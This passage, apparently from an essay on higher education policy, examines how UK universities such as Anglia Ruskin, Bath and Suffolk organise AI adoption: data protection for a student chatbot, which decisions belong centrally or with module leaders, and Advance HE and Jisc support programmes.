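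Anglia Ruskin has set targets, but the vision reports no outcomes. The university wants 80 per cent of staff to have training in AI tools relevant to their roles, and all students to graduate with basic AI literacy and ethical awareness. Staff training is easy to count, though attendance shows little about ability. Measuring students' AI literacy and ethical awareness would need a test that every student takes. The university also plans a public report on the impact of its AI use, which would be a good place to publish figures on both targets.

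Anglia Ruskin had also supported staff experiments earlier. Its *AI Collaborations Series II* lists online events in 2025, including a one-hour session in March on writing with generative AI. The Oversight Group and Hub may work best if they spread and support ideas like these. For now, the case shows that a university can set up central leadership on AI. An institution thinking of copying it should ask Anglia Ruskin what the two bodies have decided and how many staff hours they take.

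### Running services, buying tools and protecting data

Central leadership matters most for operations. If an admissions officer writes emails twice as fast but applicants still wait three weeks for another office to check their qualifications, they don't get offers any sooner. The same happens outside universities. Bobula cites a Gallup finding that only about one in ten employees at organisations using AI say it has changed how work gets done.

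Anglia Ruskin plans to use chatbots and automation in its services, and Jisc has run pilots of a chatbot for student queries, an AI-assisted marking tool and a virtual reality interview simulator. A query chatbot may be riskier than it looks, because students may tell it almost anything. For example, a student might type, "I start chemotherapy on Monday. Can I move my exam?" The university would then hold sensitive health data, and the company that runs the chatbot might too.

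Before buying the query chatbot, the university should carry out a data protection impact assessment, a written analysis of the risks to people whose data the system will handle. It would establish where the company stores conversations, who can read them, how long it keeps them and whether it can train models on them. The university can then set limits on each in the contract. Anglia Ruskin lists these assessments among its safeguards, along with bias testing and audit trails. Bias testing for the chatbot might mean asking 100 common questions in fluent English, then again as a nervous second-language speaker might phrase them, and comparing the errors. An audit trail would let staff find every student who had been given a wrong deadline. If the chatbot answered 5,000 questions a month and got 2 per cent wrong, staff would have 100 answers to correct each month.

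The University of Westminster's *AI Policy* (2025) requires staff to have every generative AI application reviewed for legal, ethical and security standards. This is thorough, but slow reviews could lead staff to use tools without telling anyone. Publishing a list of approved tools and offering a faster review for tools that handle no personal data would reduce that risk.

Staff and students also need rules simple enough to remember when they are busy. The University of Liverpool's *Golden rules* forbid uploading personal or sensitive data to an AI platform unless the user is sure that doing so complies with the university's policy and data protection law. They also forbid uploading copyrighted material without permission, including paywalled library articles. Many students probably break this rule without realising, since uploading an article for a summary is an obvious use of a chatbot.

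For leaders, Jisc publishes a strategic framework for adopting AI and a list of 16 questions for senior teams and governing boards. The framework focuses on clear direction, governance and informed decisions. The questions are meant to start a discussion about overseeing AI across the whole organisation rather than one tool at a time. The questions would be useful to a board whose members know little about AI but are accountable for how the university uses it.

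### Whether decisions belong in departments

Fleming and Harrison-Graves want senior leaders to take a strategic approach. Bobula thinks most AI strategies are aimed at the wrong level, because general principles don't reach the module, where teaching changes. He proposes that every module leader look for the single best use of AI in their module, discuss it with students, run it for a year and then refine it. A module leader may also conclude that AI has no useful place there, provided they base this on trying it and not on distaste.

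This has advantages over a central programme, because the person making the decision knows the subject and a mistake affects one module for one year. Bobula also argues that a student would meet enough good examples even if only a third or a half of module leaders found one. If a third of modules used AI, a student taking 18 would meet six on average, and the chance of meeting none would be less than one in a thousand if those modules were spread at random. But they probably wouldn't be. Computing might use AI in most of its modules and philosophy in none, and arts and humanities students already report less support.

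Somebody therefore has to look at the degree as a whole, and Bobula accepts this. He suggests that each department could have an AI lead who knows which tools the university has licensed and keeps a simple record of who is doing what. He insists that this work must count in the workload model, which a university uses to allocate staff time. If a university with 16 departments gave each lead 100 hours a year, that would total 1,600 hours, or roughly one full-time post. Only senior leaders can allocate that much time, so his proposal also depends on central decisions, and he says he is not arguing against policy.

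The better question is which decisions to make at each level. The division below is one reasonable answer.

| Decision | Who should make it | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts, data protection, tools for everyone | University leaders | Departments can't negotiate or check these well alone |
| Staff time for training and redesign | University leaders and heads of department | They control workloads |
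| Terms used in AI rules, and which skills a degree covers | Course director, within university policy | Students take several modules at once |
| Whether and how a module uses AI | Module leader | It depends on the subject and the learning outcomes |

The University of Suffolk's *GenAI Policy* already takes this approach. It allows AI use to differ by discipline, as long as the use fits institutional policy and staff explain it to students clearly and consistently. Without these conditions, module leaders would add to the conflicting rules that students already face.

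### Showing institutions how to do it

McVitty's objection is harder to answer. A university with little money, sceptical staff and no spare rooms for examinations needs to know what another university did first, what that cost and what went wrong. It gains little from hearing again that it needs a strategy.

The case studies in *Making AI work for students* could supply some of this, since the OfS and Advance HE present them as practical approaches. Bath is the more useful of the two examples Fleming and Harrison-Graves name, because staff elsewhere can read its detailed guidance and copy how it sorts assessments. The Anglia Ruskin example outlines a structure but leaves out the budget and decisions that would help someone build one. McVitty's complaint about minimal examples therefore seems a little harsh on Bath but fair on Anglia Ruskin.

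The report's prompts could help a committee discover that nobody is responsible for, say, checking AI-written teaching materials, but the committee would still have to find someone with the time to do it. Fleming had already put questions to institutions in 2025, including how they assure staff and students about data security, so the sector already had enough questions and needed other kinds of help.

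Advance HE's Change Academy on AI, planned for early 2027, is more promising because teams will work on problems at their own institutions. The earlier programme in Advance HE's *Educational Transformation* ran online for six months in 2025–26 and combined workshops, "challenge labs", reflection and a final showcase. Member institutions could take part at no extra cost. If the AI version follows the same pattern, a team could bring a problem such as 40 modules that rely on unsupervised essays, and compare its plan with those of other universities with the same problem.

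The new programme would still take time that poorer institutions struggle to find. A team of five spending three hours a week for 26 weeks would use 390 hours. The 2025–26 programme was also open only to members, so small colleges outside Advance HE may get nothing from the new one unless participants publish what they learn. Another option for senior leaders is AI and the Changing Institution, a programme that Advance HE's *Operating in the AI enabled institution* describes as helping them turn scattered AI activity into a coherent approach. Advance HE has not yet published details of that programme.

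Other bodies are also producing practical help. QAA's *AI literacy and authentic assessment* is a shared project in which universities including Bath, Leeds and Sheffield Hallam examine their practice through workshops and case studies. Jisc spent the year to August 2026 testing three marking and feedback tools, Graide, KEATH and TeacherMatic, alongside general chatbots, to see whether they could cut workload without lowering quality. It planned to publish the findings in autumn 2026, for use by institutions including colleges that can't afford their own trials.

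A six-month Change Academy that starts early in 2027 would finish around the summer, probably too late to change many assessments for that autumn. An institution with urgent problems would do better to borrow Bath's guidance now, give one person in each department a few paid hours a week, and bring to the Academy whatever they find difficult.
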